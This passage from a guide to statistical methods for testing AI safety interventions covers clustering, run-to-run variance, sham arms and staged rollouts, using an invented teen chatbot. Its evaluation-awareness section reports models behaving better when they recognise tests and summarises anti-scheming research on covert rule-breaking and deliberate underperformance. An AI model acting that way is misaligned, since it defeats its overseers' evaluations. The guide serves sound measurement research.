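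Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing where practicable, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions. Most chatbots also give a different reply each time, so it helps to ask each question several times and average the scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives typical figures for a coding test with 164 questions. Two models would have to differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging. Once averaging has mostly removed the random variation in replies, only new questions will make the result more precise.

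Pairing matters less when the effect is large. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) tested an added instruction by having four models each answer 300 versions of medical questions with and without it. Unsafe overconfidence fell from 49.3% of answers to 24.7%. The paired interval for the fall was 21.8 to 27.7 percentage points, and an unpaired one would have been about 21 to 28. The choice of AI judge created more doubt, because the size of the improvement depended on it.

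Pairing also isn't always possible. A teenager who has had a conversation with one version of the chatbot can't have the same conversation afresh with the other.

### Prompts that resemble each other

Developers often write a few dozen templates, such as "My friend wants to know how to ___", and fill each one in several ways. A model that falls for a template once will probably fall for it again, so ten prompts from one template tell the developer less than ten unrelated prompts. The standard correction is the design effect:

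Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a template are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than results from different templates, and 1 if they are all the same. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives roughly the number of independent prompts they are equivalent to.

With 500 prompts from 50 templates and a ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 prompts give as much information as about 135 independent prompts. Writing ten times as many prompts from the same templates would raise that number only to about 163. Using 500 prompts from 250 templates, two from each, would raise it to about 385.

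If the model passed all 500 prompts, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.6% on its failure rate, but with the equivalent of 135 prompts the bound is about 2.2%. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in such formulas is only an approximation, and recommends also reporting an interval from a statistical model that accounts for the clustering.

The correction can be large. Miller measured it on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The correct standard error was about three times the naive one, which makes the 9,622 questions worth roughly 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, with about three questions per passage, the two errors differed by only 10%. A developer can also account for clustering by resampling. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) redraws whole questions at random, each with all its paraphrases,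 so that the spread of the redrawn results reflects the number of questions. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that calculates clustered standard errors and sample sizes.

One person's conversations also form a cluster. If each teenager in the company's test has five conversations and ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and the company needs about 9,500 conversations per arm instead of 5,300.

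Adding more prompts can't reduce the error caused by the choice of grader. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used three AI judges to score 141 answers that four chatbots gave to safety prompts. Disagreements involving the judges accounted for 73% of the uncertainty in the overall safety score. Messing projected that using three judges and three wordings of the scoring prompt, instead of one of each, would halve the standard error at nine times the cost. As with human raters, a judge's leniency matters less when the same judge scores both arms.

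### One training run is one case

Training runs that use the same method differ because chance affects details such as the order of the examples. A random number called the seed controls much of this randomness. A developer testing whether a training method works therefore has to measure sample size in training runs, not prompts.

Suppose the company trains six copies of its model, three with the new safety training and three without. The treated copies fail on 2%, 6% and 10% of prompts, and the controls on 8%, 10% and 15%. The averages are 6% and 11%, a difference of five points. The standard error depends on how much the runs in each arm vary:

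√(s₁² ÷ k₁ + s₂² ÷ k₂) = √(4.0² ÷ 3 + 3.6² ÷ 3) = 3.1 percentage points

Here s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the failure rates in the two arms, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of runs. With so few runs, the 95% interval has to extend about 2.8 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96. That gives an interval of about −4 to 14 points, which includes zero, so the training may have had no effect.

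If each copy had answered 1,000 prompts and the company had treated all 6,000 answers as independent, it would have calculated a standard error of 0.7 points and considered the result certain. Even a million prompts per copy would not change the standard error of 3.1 points, because the six copies' failure rates would still differ just as much. To detect a five-point difference with 80% power, the company would need about ten runs in each arm.

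If the company chose at random which runs got the training, it can also check the result by counting the possible assignments. There are 20 ways to choose three runs out of six, and three of them give a treated average of 6% or lower, so chance alone would produce a result this good 15% of the time. With three runs per arm, even the best possible result would occur by chance one time in 20, or one in ten if the company counts equally large differences in either direction. It needs at least four runs per arm to get below 5% when counting both directions.

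### How much runs differ

The best recent evidence on safety training comes from *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). They pretrained small models on 25 sets of pretraining data (the bulk text from which a model first learns language), with three runs per set, then gave each pretrained model the same safety training in two separate runs. The resulting 150 models each answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. The standard deviation of the failure rate was 2.7 percentage points between pretraining runs, 2.1 points between safety training runs, and only 0.15 points from random variation in the answers. An estimate of the average failure rate for a set of pretraining data had a standard error of 3.44 points when based on one model, and 1.99 points when based on three models from separate pretraining runs.

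A developer testing safety training would usually start every run from the same pretrained model, so only the standard deviation of 2.1 points would apply. With one run per arm, the standard error of the difference would be 2.1 × √2, or about 3 points, and a gap of less than 6 points could easily be luck. Detecting a two-point fall would take about 18 runs per arm. These figures show that results can vary a lot between runs, but they are not a reliable guide to how many runs another test needs, because the models had only a billion parameters and failed on about half the prompts, according to the automatic judge. A product that fails on 4% of prompts would probably vary by fewer points, but the developer would need to measure the variation to be sure.

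Chang and colleagues compared which of 91 attack templates worked best on different models. Two models had the same best template in 67% of cases when only the safety training had been repeated, but in 27% when the pretraining runs were different. Developers who pretrain a new model should therefore run a new search for weaknesses instead of relying on the list from an earlier model.

Other researchers have found similar variation. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, gave two models further training on harmless material and repeated each run with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%, depending on the seed. Every setting still left the models substantially more harmful than before, so the variation didn't change the main conclusion.

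Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, showed that adding test data does little to reduce the spread between seeds. They measured how unequally a speech-recognition model served people with different accents. When they enlarged the test from 2,333 recordings to 8,998, the usual error bar became nine times narrower, but the spread between seeds only fell from 1.27 to 1.22 on their scale.

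A few runs can be enough if the effect is large. *DACE* (2026) compared two safety training methods with three runs each. On one set of jailbreaks, the attack success rates differed by 12.83 points, with standard deviations between runs of 1.55 and 0.70. That difference is about 13 times its standard error, which is too large to attribute to chance. The differences on tests of ordinary helpfulness were much smaller, and *DACE* treats them as noise.

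### What a developer with one large run can claim

Many developers can afford to train their largest model only once, but they can still make a strong claim about that copy. If it fails on 6% of prompts, a copy without the safety training fails on 11%, and a paired, clustered analysis shows a clear difference, the trained copy is safer on prompts of that kind. This may be all that matters for a release decision, because users will get that copy and not an average of the copies the developer might have trained. But from one run, the developer can't claim that the training method generally cuts failures by five points or that it will do so on the next model.

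*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models, says that one run is enough for a quantity the developer can measure repeatedly within the run, such as how fast the model produces text. It says more runs are needed to show a two-point gain in accuracy from training, or to support any claim that a method is stable.

Generating new answers from the same model doesn't show how much the results would vary if the model were retrained. *SHARD* (2026), a paper on safety training, sampled the answers to 50 prompts five times because repeating the training for every model was not feasible. The results barely changed, which shows that the effect was not due to chance in the sampling, but the paper rightly says that resampling is no substitute for retraining.

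A very large effect can be convincing even when each setting is run only once. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) trained an AI tutor once under each of several settings and had no measure of how much runs vary, so it draws no conclusions from small differences between settings. But the tutoring collapsed in 100% of cases under every setting, and again on 200 new cases. Because each setting was a separate run, the collapse had in effect been repeated several times, and bad luck is a very unlikely explanation.

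A developer whose result is less dramatic can repeat the comparison on smaller models, with perhaps ten runs in each arm, and see whether the large run fits the pattern. The spread between small runs is only a rough guide to the spread between large ones. For example, when Ginjala and colleagues roughly doubled their training data, the number of runs needed to detect the same gap between ethnic groups fell from five to one. Still, if the training helps in nearly all of the small runs and the large run shows a similar improvement, the developer has a reasonable case that the method works, which the large run alone would not have supported.

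## Comparing a model with and without the intervention before release

The quickest controlled test takes place before any user sees the change. The invented company ran a paired test of this kind, and failures fell from 10% to 8% of 1,000 prompts with the added instruction. The instruction may not have caused the drop, because something else could have differed between the two arms.

### Setting up the test

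The company first fixes the model version, the filter, the setting for how random the replies are, and the AI grader, so that only the instruction differs. If it rents the model from another firm, that firm may update the model under the same name, so the company should ask for a dated version and record it.

The company then lists every run it needs and shuffles the list. With 1,000 prompts, two arms and five repeats, there are 10,000 runs. If the company ran all the controls on Monday and everything else on Tuesday, a change to the provider's software on Monday night would look like an effect of the instruction. Shuffling spreads the effects of any such change across both arms. Each run also needs a fresh conversation, so nothing the model wrote in one arm can influence its reply in the other.

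In a multiple-choice test, the company should also shuffle the answer options, because models tend to favour certain positions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) cites research in which reordering the options changed accuracy by 13 to 75%.

Running each prompt several times makes the estimate more precise and reveals prompts on which the model is unreliable. A model that fails on a prompt 10% of the time will pass a single run 90% of the time, but will pass all of five runs only 59% of the time.

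Blinding the scorers is harder when the intervention is an added instruction, because the model sometimes repeats the instruction in its reply ("I've been asked to encourage you to sleep"). The company can cut such sentences before scoring if they don't affect whether the reply is harmful.

Long conversations are harder to match. Both arms can start with the same message from a teenager, but the model's first replies will differ, and a real teenager would react differently to each. The company could send both arms the same scripted messages, which keeps them comparable but can make the teenager seem to ignore the chatbot's replies. It could instead have another AI model play the teenager, which is more natural but adds random variation, so the test will need more conversations.

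### Adding a sham arm

Adding an instruction can change a model's replies regardless of what the instruction says. It makes the prompt longer, for example, and may lead the model to treat the conversation as more formal. A sham arm measures this effect, much as a placebo does in a drug trial. The company writes a second instruction of the same length and tone about something irrelevant, such as how to write dates, and puts it in the same place.

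Suppose the model fails on 10% of prompts with no instruction, 9% with a sham instruction and 8% with the real one. Half of the improvement then comes from having any instruction at all. The company may not mind, since its users get the full two-point improvement either way. But the advice about bedtime accounts for only one of those points, and it would be wrong to expect the same advice to reduce failures by two points in a prompt that already contains 30 other instructions.

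For safety training, the sham is an equal amount of extra training on ordinary material. The company also needs to test the untouched model, because Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless material can make a model less safe. Suppose the untouched model fails on 10% of prompts, the sham-trained one on 13% and the safety-trained one on 8%. The safety material lowers the failure rate by five points compared with ordinary material, but users will see it fall by only two. Reporting only the comparison with the sham would make the training look more than twice as useful as it is.

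### Safety reminders for medical models

Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested AI models with and without a short reminder to see whether it made them less likely to follow dangerous orders in a hospital. Their study appeared in *Communications Medicine* on September 26, 2026. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions*, a March preprint by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2026), describes the method in detail.

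Each of 20 models played a hospital worker who was asked to do something unsafe, such as skip arranging the follow-up blood tests recommended in a patient's notes because the staff were busy. The model chose among four actions, two harmful and two safe. The request was either worded neutrally or accompanied by one of six kinds of pressure, such as an order from a senior doctor or a threat of a bad evaluation.

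The researchers made 601 cases. They wrote 50 templates and used Claude 4.5 Sonnet to expand them into 501 variants. For the other 100 cases, they took recommendations from real, anonymised hospital discharge notes and added a request to ignore those recommendations.

The study used three reminders, placed just before the answer options. According to Omar's supplement to the study, *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm*, one told the model to stop, verify or escalate if an option conflicted with policy or the law. Another told it to choose the option with the least immediate risk to the patient and to document a plan. The third told it to check things like identity and consent and not to act on ambiguous instructions.

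| Cases | Harmful choices without a reminder | Harmful choices with a reminder | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 variants of written templates | 10.6% | 7.2% | 3.4 points |
| 100 cases from discharge notes | 46.6% | 24.5% | 22.1 points |
| All 601 | 16.6% | 10.1% | 6.5 points |

The overall fall of 6.5 points depends on the mix of cases. If half of them had come from discharge notes, the fall would have been about 13 points. The reminders also had a larger effect than the pressure did. According to the counts in the supplement, models without a reminder made harmful choices 16.1% of the time when the request was neutral and 17.6% when a senior doctor gave the order.

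Market Business News reported that 19 of the 20 models made fewer harmful choices with a reminder. If the reminders did nothing and each model was equally likely to get better or worse, at least 19 would improve in only about one in 50,000 studies. This figure somewhat overstates the certainty, because the models all answered the same cases and some may have learned from similar data, but the result is still good evidence that the reminders had an effect in this test.

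It is less clear what the reminders changed in the models. The runs without a reminder had no sham text in its place. The reminders also resemble the right answers, because they tell the model to verify or escalate and many of the safe options begin with words like "Escalate to". A model could do better by matching the words, which would not help it much in a hospital, where it would not have four options to choose from. The company could check for this by asking for free-text replies to the same cases.

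The supplement's counts also point to a possible side effect. One of the two safe options was usually to carry out the proper care, and the other was usually to escalate the problem or propose a workaround. The reminders raised the share of the second option from 25.8% to 38.7%. Half of that rise matches a fall in harmful choices, and the other half matches a fall in the first safe option. The increase could mean many extra interruptions for senior staff. Because every case contained an unsafe request, the study can't show how often a reminder would make a model question a safe one.

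In the preprint, Omar and colleagues acknowledge that they used multiple-choice questions outside any working hospital system, tested one generation of models and did not compare them with human clinicians. According to Market Business News, the published paper calls the work a proof of concept and states that it does not estimate clinical risk in deployed systems. The preprint lists proprietary models among the 20, while Market Business News describes the models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download them. A hospital that uses a commercial chatbot should therefore test the reminder on that chatbot. UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices* reported that the researchers recommend retesting after each model update.

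Other tests have found that the effect of a prompt depends heavily on the model. Nakao and Takemoto (2026), in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions for a simulated care robot. A defensive prompt reduced violations only modestly among the least safe models. *Safety-Oriented Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Risk-Based Management* (2026) tested models' advice on abnormal cervical screening results. With a set of prompts based on medical guidelines, the share of replies free of unsafe major errors rose from 80% to 98.9% for Gemini 3 Flash, but reached only 75% for DeepSeek V3.2, up from 58.9%.

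### Why ten million outputs are not ten million cases

The Mount Sinai study produced 10,096,800 outputs by running 601 cases on 20 models with 7 framings (neutral and the six pressures), 3 wordings of each framing and 4 reminder settings (none and the three reminders), repeating each combination 10 times.

Most of these outputs are near-copies of each other. Market Business News reported that in 80.4% of the groups of ten identical runs, the model gave the same category of answer all ten times. In those groups, the last nine runs added almost nothing to the first. (The remaining groups are useful in another way, because some of them switched between safe and harmful answers, which means a hospital can't rely on having seen one safe answer.)

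The preprint's main comparison treats every output as a separate case and gives a 95% interval of 6.4 to 6.5 points for the overall fall. This interval is much too narrow for estimating how well the reminders would work on new cases. Omar and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for differences between the 20 AI models, but not for cases that resemble each other.

A rough calculation gives a more realistic interval. If all the variants of a template behaved alike, the 601 cases would carry about as much information as 70 unrelated ones. If the effect of the reminders also varied between cases with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error would be 15 ÷ √70 = 1.8 points, and the interval would run from about 3 to 10 points. The reminders would still clearly have helped, but they might prevent as few as three harmful choices in 100 or as many as ten. The researchers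 would need more templates and more discharge notes to narrow that range.

The cervical screening study adjusted its intervals to account for similar answers within each scenario, and the interval for DeepSeek V3.2 with the guideline prompts runs from 63.2% to 84%.

### When the test conditions change the score

A developer usually tests a model by sending it a question and reading the answer. In a product, the model often sits inside a scaffold, a program that breaks up tasks, gives the model tools or passes its answers to other copies of the model. Gringras tested six leading models from February 2026 with and without three kinds of scaffold to see whether their safety scores changed. The tests covered social bias, truthfulness, needless refusals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and produced 60,112 scored answers.

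Two of the scaffolds each lowered the share of safe answers by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In one, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and in the other, several agents work on the question. Before collecting the data, Gringras had set two points as the largest difference to treat as negligible, and both results were within that limit. Setting a limit in advance is better than concluding that there is no effect because a difference was not statistically significant, since any difference can fail to reach significance in a small enough test.

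The third scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, gives each part to a separate worker and combines their answers. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 percentage points. Gringras found that the splitting step usually dropped the multiple-choice options, so the workers answered an open-ended question and a final step had to turn their answers into a choice.

Question format affects scores a great deal even without a scaffold. When Gringras gave models the same questions with and without answer options, the scores differed by about 5 to 20 points on most of the tests. Models scored 4.8 points higher on social bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy without the options. But software scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the open ones, so the difference could come from the missing options or the scoring method. Gringras therefore doesn't conclude that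 removing the options makes a model safer.

Developers should use the same format and scoring to test a model with and without the intervention. The format can also limit how much improvement the test can detect. Gringras notes that a model can score 90% on a bias test with answer options and 99% without them. An intervention that prevents biased answers could raise the first score by at most ten points and the second by at most one.

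The averages also hide large differences between models. On the same sycophancy questions, the map-reduce scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Meta's Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. A developer that tests its safety training on the bare model therefore can't assume the improvement will carry over to the product. A developer with time for only one test should test the configuration that users will get.

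The questions in Gringras's original pre-registration that were supposed to measure sycophancy turned out to measure factual recall. Gringras registered a proper sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the original questions as a control with no safety content. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested, which may have introduced a bias that more data can't remove. The map-reduce result held up without Opus 4.6, but Gringras asks for an independent team to repeat the study with software built by a different model.

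### A model that recognises the test

Test prompts often look artificial, and a capable model may recognise them as tests, which is called evaluation awareness. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will be too good both with and without the intervention. It is a bigger problem if the intervention makes the model better at recognising tests, because then the failure rate can fall without any change in how the model treats real users.

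Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it takes to be real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. Before safety training it recognises 10% of the company's tests, and afterwards it recognises 60%.

Before: 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 2% = 18.2%

After: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%

Measured misbehaviour could halve while the model still misbehaves in 20% of the situations it believes are real. Freezing the version, shuffling the runs and blinding the scorers would not reveal this. Adding a comparison model given sham training might, if the sham training raised the model's awareness of being tested by the same amount as the safety training. Ordinary training material may not do that, because it doesn't look like safety tests, as the examples used in safety training often do.

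*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of training meant to reduce scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception before acting. They then measured how often the models took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training material. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

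These models write out their reasoning before they act, so the researchers could look for passages where a model wrote that it was probably being tested. These passages became more common after the training.

Setting those runs aside and comparing the rest is not enough, because the training changes which runs are left. If the trained model recognises all the obvious tests, its remaining runs come from the most realistic tests, while the untrained model's remaining runs include many obvious ones. The two groups are then not comparable, which is the same confounding that affected the families who switched on the break reminder.

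The researchers instead edited the written reasoning so that it either did or did not treat the situation as a test, then had the same model continue from each version in the same situation. Models took covert actions less often when the reasoning suggested a test and more often when it suggested otherwise. This shows that awareness of being tested reduces misbehaviour, at least in these models. Because the training had also increased this awareness, the researchers wrote that they could not rule out that the improvement was partly due to it.

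More frequent recognition of tests is unlikely to be the whole cause of the fall in o3's covert actions from 13% to 0.4%. If the training had changed nothing else, o3 would have had to recognise at least 97% of the tests afterwards, which is a very high rate for tests that varied so much. That rate is still possible, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, and altering its reasoning can only reveal the effect of what it writes.

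A developer with a few days can do a simpler version of this. It can build some tests from real conversations, with the users' permission and their personal details removed, and check whether the intervention helps as much on these as on the artificial prompts. In a separate run, it can also ask both versions of the model whether each transcript comes from a test. If the version with the intervention is no better at this than the version without it, evaluation awareness becomes a less plausible explanation for the improvement.

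### A final test that nobody has tuned on

The company could write 20 versions of the instruction, run each on the same 1,000 prompts and keep the best. This is a sensible way to choose an instruction, but the chosen version's score on those prompts is an unreliable estimate of how well it works.

Suppose none of the 20 instructions has any effect. With the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, half of the false alarms will look like improvements, so each instruction has a 2.5% chance of appearing to work. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one appears to work is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or 40%. With the standard error of 0.63 points from the company's paired test, the best-scoring instruction will appear to cut failures by about 1.2 points on average.

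The remedy is to set aside some prompts at the beginning, choose the winning instruction without them, and then test it on them once. Luck in the first round doesn't carry over to the second, so a useless instruction will on average show no improvement. The set-aside group has to be large enough to test the company's claim by itself, so the company should work out its size first and develop the instruction on the rest.

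If the winner does badly on the final set, the company can accidentally spoil it by reading the failures, adjusting the instruction and running the test again. The set is then development material, and the company needs new prompts. To guard against this, a colleague who isn't working on the instruction can hold the final set and report only the result.

The choice of prompts for the final set also determines what the test can show. If the company splits the prompts at random, both sets will contain prompts from the same templates, and the final test will show only that the result wasn't luck. To find out whether the instruction works on unfamiliar requests, the company has to hold back whole templates or topics for the final set. *When helpfulness backfires* (2025) used a similar test on models that went along with illogical medical requests, such as ones that treated two equivalent drugs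 as different. After training models to reject such requests, the researchers tested them on kinds of request outside the training material and checked that they still did well on general tests.

Trying many ways of analysing the data causes the same problem as trying many interventions. In Gringras's study, replacing the AI judge with a program that looked for refusal keywords would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings. Gringras listed 29 analysis choices in advance and, in an exploratory analysis, recalculated the results under 384 combinations of some of them.

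A final test set matters more as the number of candidates grows, and AI agents can try many. In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of automated researchers, AI agents that develop and test fixes for a model's failures. The agents worked on ten failures, with held-out tests to check their fixes, and 28 human researchers worked on seven of them. The agents' average over ten failures isn't directly comparable with the humans' average over seven, because the three extra failures may have been easier or harder than the rest. Even on the same seven, a fair comparison would require giving both groups the same time, computing power and number of attempts at the final test.

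## Randomising users in a live product

Tests on prompts show how a model replies, but a company needs real users to find out whether a break reminder gets teenagers off the chatbot before midnight. Software companies often give a new feature to a small share of users first, in case it breaks something. If the company picks those users at random, the release is also a randomised trial and takes little extra time.

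### Turning a release into a trial

The invented company has 10,000 teenage accounts. Its software converts each account name into a random-looking number from 0 to 99 that stays the same at every visit. In the first week, accounts numbered 0 to 9 get the reminder. If nothing goes wrong, the company widens the release to numbers 0 to 49, and later to 0 to 89. The last tenth is a holdout, a randomly chosen group that goes without the intervention for a time after release so the company can keep measuring its effect. If late-night chatting rises at any stage, the company withdraws the reminder.

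Suppose again that the reminder cuts the share of accounts chatting past midnight from 16% to 14%. The table shows the 95% interval the company would get from one week of data at each stage if it estimated the drop at exactly two percentage points.

| Accounts with the reminder | Accounts without it | Interval for the fall, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9,000 | −0.3 to 4.3 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.6 to 3.4 |
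| 9,000 | 1,000 | −0.4 to 4.4 |

The first stage could reveal a disaster, such as a bug that doubles late-night chatting, but it can't confirm a two-point fall. The even split is the most precise, so a company in a hurry should move to it quickly and do most of its measuring there. The holdout is no more precise than the first stage in any one week, but it can run for months and show whether teenagers start to ignore the reminder.

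The company has to compare the arms within each week before it combines the weeks. Suppose the first stage runs in term time and the even split runs in the school holidays, when late-night chatting rises to 30% without the reminder and 28% with it. If the company pools the two weeks, late-night chatting averages 25.7% with the reminder and 21.0% without it. The reminder then appears to keep nearly five teenagers in 100 awake, although it helped in both weeks. The pooled comparison is wrong because most of the data with the reminder comes from the holidays.

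Some teenagers will switch the reminder off. The company should still count them in the arm they were randomly assigned to, which researchers call an intention-to-treat analysis. The teenagers who leave it on may be those who would have gone to bed anyway, so counting only them would bring back the confounding that randomisation removed. If half of them switch it off and late-night chatting falls by two points across the whole arm, the fall among those who kept it on was about four points, provided the reminder had no effect on the others. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a workshop paper that sets out 33 guidelines, recommends intention to treat as the main analysis and this kind of adjustment as a check.

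Teenagers who delete the app need the same care. A teenager who leaves in irritation no longer chats past midnight on this chatbot, so the company's outcome measure counts that teenager as a success. The company should therefore also report how many accounts left each arm.

### When users affect one another

Randomising accounts individually works if one teenager's reminder doesn't affect other teenagers. But if half of a group of friends go to bed at midnight, the others may follow. Suppose the reminder lowers late-night chatting from 16% to 14% among those who get it, and their example lowers it from 16% to 15% among those who don't. The trial will show a fall of one point, when the real effect is two. A trial can also overstate the effect. If a boy with the reminder keeps chatting on his sister's account, and her account is in the comparison arm, his chatting raises that arm's figure.

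The company can reduce both problems by giving the reminder to whole households, schools or regions. This loses some precision, because teenagers at the same school behave alike. With 100 schools of 100 teenagers each and a within-school similarity (ρ) of 0.02, the design effect is 2.98, so 10,000 teenagers provide about as much information as 3,400 independent ones. The interval for the even split widens from 0.6–3.4 points to between −0.4 and 4.4. Assigning by household loses much less precision, because two teenagers per household give a design effect of only 1.3 even with a ρ of 0.3. The company should choose the smallest unit that contains most of the influence. If it assigned six regions, three to each arm, it would have the same problem as with six training runs, and adding users in each region would barely help.

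Some schools may refuse to join a trial unless they are certain to get the reminder, or the company may only be able to set up a few schools a week. A stepped-wedge design suits both cases. Every group starts without the intervention, then the groups switch to it one after another in random order until all have it. In the table below, late-night chatting falls by one point a week because exams are approaching, and the reminder lowers it by another two points. Bold figures are from weeks with the reminder.

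| Schools | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | **17%** | **16%** | **15%** | **14%** |
| Group B | 20% | 19% | **16%** | **15%** | **14%** |
| Group C | 20% | 19% | 18% | **15%** | **14%** |
| Group D | 20% | 19% | 18% | 17% | **14%** |

The bold figures average 15% and the others 19%, so simply comparing the two averages would give an effect of four points. Comparing groups within the same week gives the correct effect, which is two points. That comparison is possible only in weeks 2, 3 and 4, because nobody has the reminder in the first week and everybody has it in the last. A plain trial with half the schools in each arm would allow a comparison in all five weeks, and it is usually the better choice when time is short. The stepped wedge is also harder to interpret if the reminder wears off, because in any week some schools have had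 it for longer than others.

### Looking at the results early

A company worried about its users will want to check the results before the trial ends, but each check is another chance to mistake luck for an effect. Suppose the reminder does nothing, and the company tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data comes in. It will announce a false result about 14% of the time, or about 19% of the time with ten checks instead of five. Five unrelated tests would give a false result 23% of the time, but the rate is lower here because the five checks share much of their data.

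Group-sequential methods solve this by setting a stricter threshold for each look, so that the risk of a false alarm over the whole trial stays at 5%. The company has to decide in advance how many looks it will take and when. The two best-known sets of thresholds, for five evenly spaced looks, are:

| Look | p-value needed to stop (Pocock) | p-value needed to stop (O'Brien–Fleming) |
|---|---|---|
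| 1 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

The company's test of its self-harm training needed 5,300 conversations per arm with a single look at the end. It would need up to about 6,500 with Pocock's thresholds and 5,450 with O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's thresholds give a better chance of stopping early, while O'Brien and Fleming's make an early stop almost impossible unless the effect is very large. To stop the test at the first look, with 1,060 conversations per arm, the harmful share would have to fall by about 1.9 percentage points under Pocock's thresholds and 3.6 under O'Brien and Fleming's. Since the starting rate is only 4%, a fall of 3.6 points would mean the training had removed nearly all the harm.

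People watch a live product's dashboards all day, so limiting them to a fixed number of looks at the results may be unrealistic. Always-valid intervals let the company look whenever it likes and stop for any reason, because they are wide enough that, with 95% probability, the true effect stays inside them throughout the trial. A common type is at least one and a half times as wide as an ordinary interval, so the company would need about 2.4 times as much data for the same precision. That could be worthwhile for a product with millions of users, but it would be hard for a company with 10,000.

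A company can stop a trial for harm on weaker evidence than it would need to declare success. If late-night chatting seems to rise with the reminder, the company loses little by withdrawing the reminder on weak evidence, since it can bring it back later. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends writing down beforehand the numbers that will trigger a review, a pause or a halt. Without them, people who want the feature to succeed will have to decide in the middle of the trial how much harm is too much.

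### What the comparison arm should receive

As with an added instruction, the right comparison depends on what the company wants to know. It should compare the reminder with the current product to decide whether to release it. But any interruption might send some teenagers to bed, so testing whether the advice to take a break matters requires comparing the reminder with a sham, such as a midnight message about how to change the chat's colours.

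Users can also respond to what they believe about a product. *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, published by Druart, Faria and colleagues in March 2026, is a plan for reviewing how researchers handle this in trials of health chatbots. Possible controls include a waiting list, the patient's usual care, educational material, another active treatment and a sham app. Druart and colleagues write that a good control may have to match the chatbot in time, attention, appearance and interactivity. A trial that compares a lively chatbot with a leaflet may exaggerate the chatbot's benefit, because people also respond to attention and to expecting to get better. A sham that accidentally contains something helpful will hide a real benefit.

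They expect to find that many trials have poorly matched controls and give little justification for them. This is a hypothesis, because they submitted the plan before they began formally screening studies. They also intend to check whether the type of control is associated with the direction of the result. An association would be worth knowing about, but it could have other causes, such as careful researchers choosing both better controls and harder outcomes.

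A sham intervention is easier to justify for a wellness chatbot than for a safeguard. A sham message about chat colours, shown at midnight, leaves no one worse off, but giving users a fake helpline number would be indefensible.

### Whether to withhold a safeguard

A company that keeps a holdout deliberately leaves some users without a safeguard it hopes will protect them. The argument for doing so is that the company doesn't yet know whether the safeguard helps or harms. A company that releases it to everyone is also experimenting on its users, but will learn much less without a comparison arm. The harm from a small holdout can be modest. If the reminder works, keeping 1,000 accounts without it means about 20 more teenagers chatting past midnight each week, compared with 200 if nobody gets it.

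There are serious objections. The teenagers in the holdout are children who may not know they are in a trial, and they carry the risk while later users and the company get most of the benefit. A company could also call a delay "research" when the real reason is that the safeguard reduces usage. And some safeguards, such as fixing a bug that displays instructions for self-injury, are so likely to help that they don't need a randomised trial.

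The objections are strongest when the harm is severe and rare, which is also when the company learns very little from a holdout. Suppose one teenager in 10,000 is seriously injured each month after using the chatbot, and a filter would halve that. In a holdout of 1,000 teenagers, the company would expect 0.1 injuries a month, compared with 0.05 if those teenagers had the filter. No trial of that size could detect the difference, so the company would be exposing teenagers to danger without learning whether the filter works.

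A holdout therefore seems reasonable when there is real doubt about the safeguard, the harm is mild enough to tolerate for a few weeks, and the trial is large enough to resolve that doubt. Otherwise, the company can give everyone the safeguard and randomise its details. For example, where California requires a break reminder every three hours, the company could compare that with an hourly reminder, or compare two wordings of the same message. *Principles and Guidelines* also calls for informed consent, ethical review and an offer to give the comparison group access to the AI after the study. For a safeguard, the equivalent is to switch it on for the holdout group as soon as the evidence shows that it works.

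### The update that users liked

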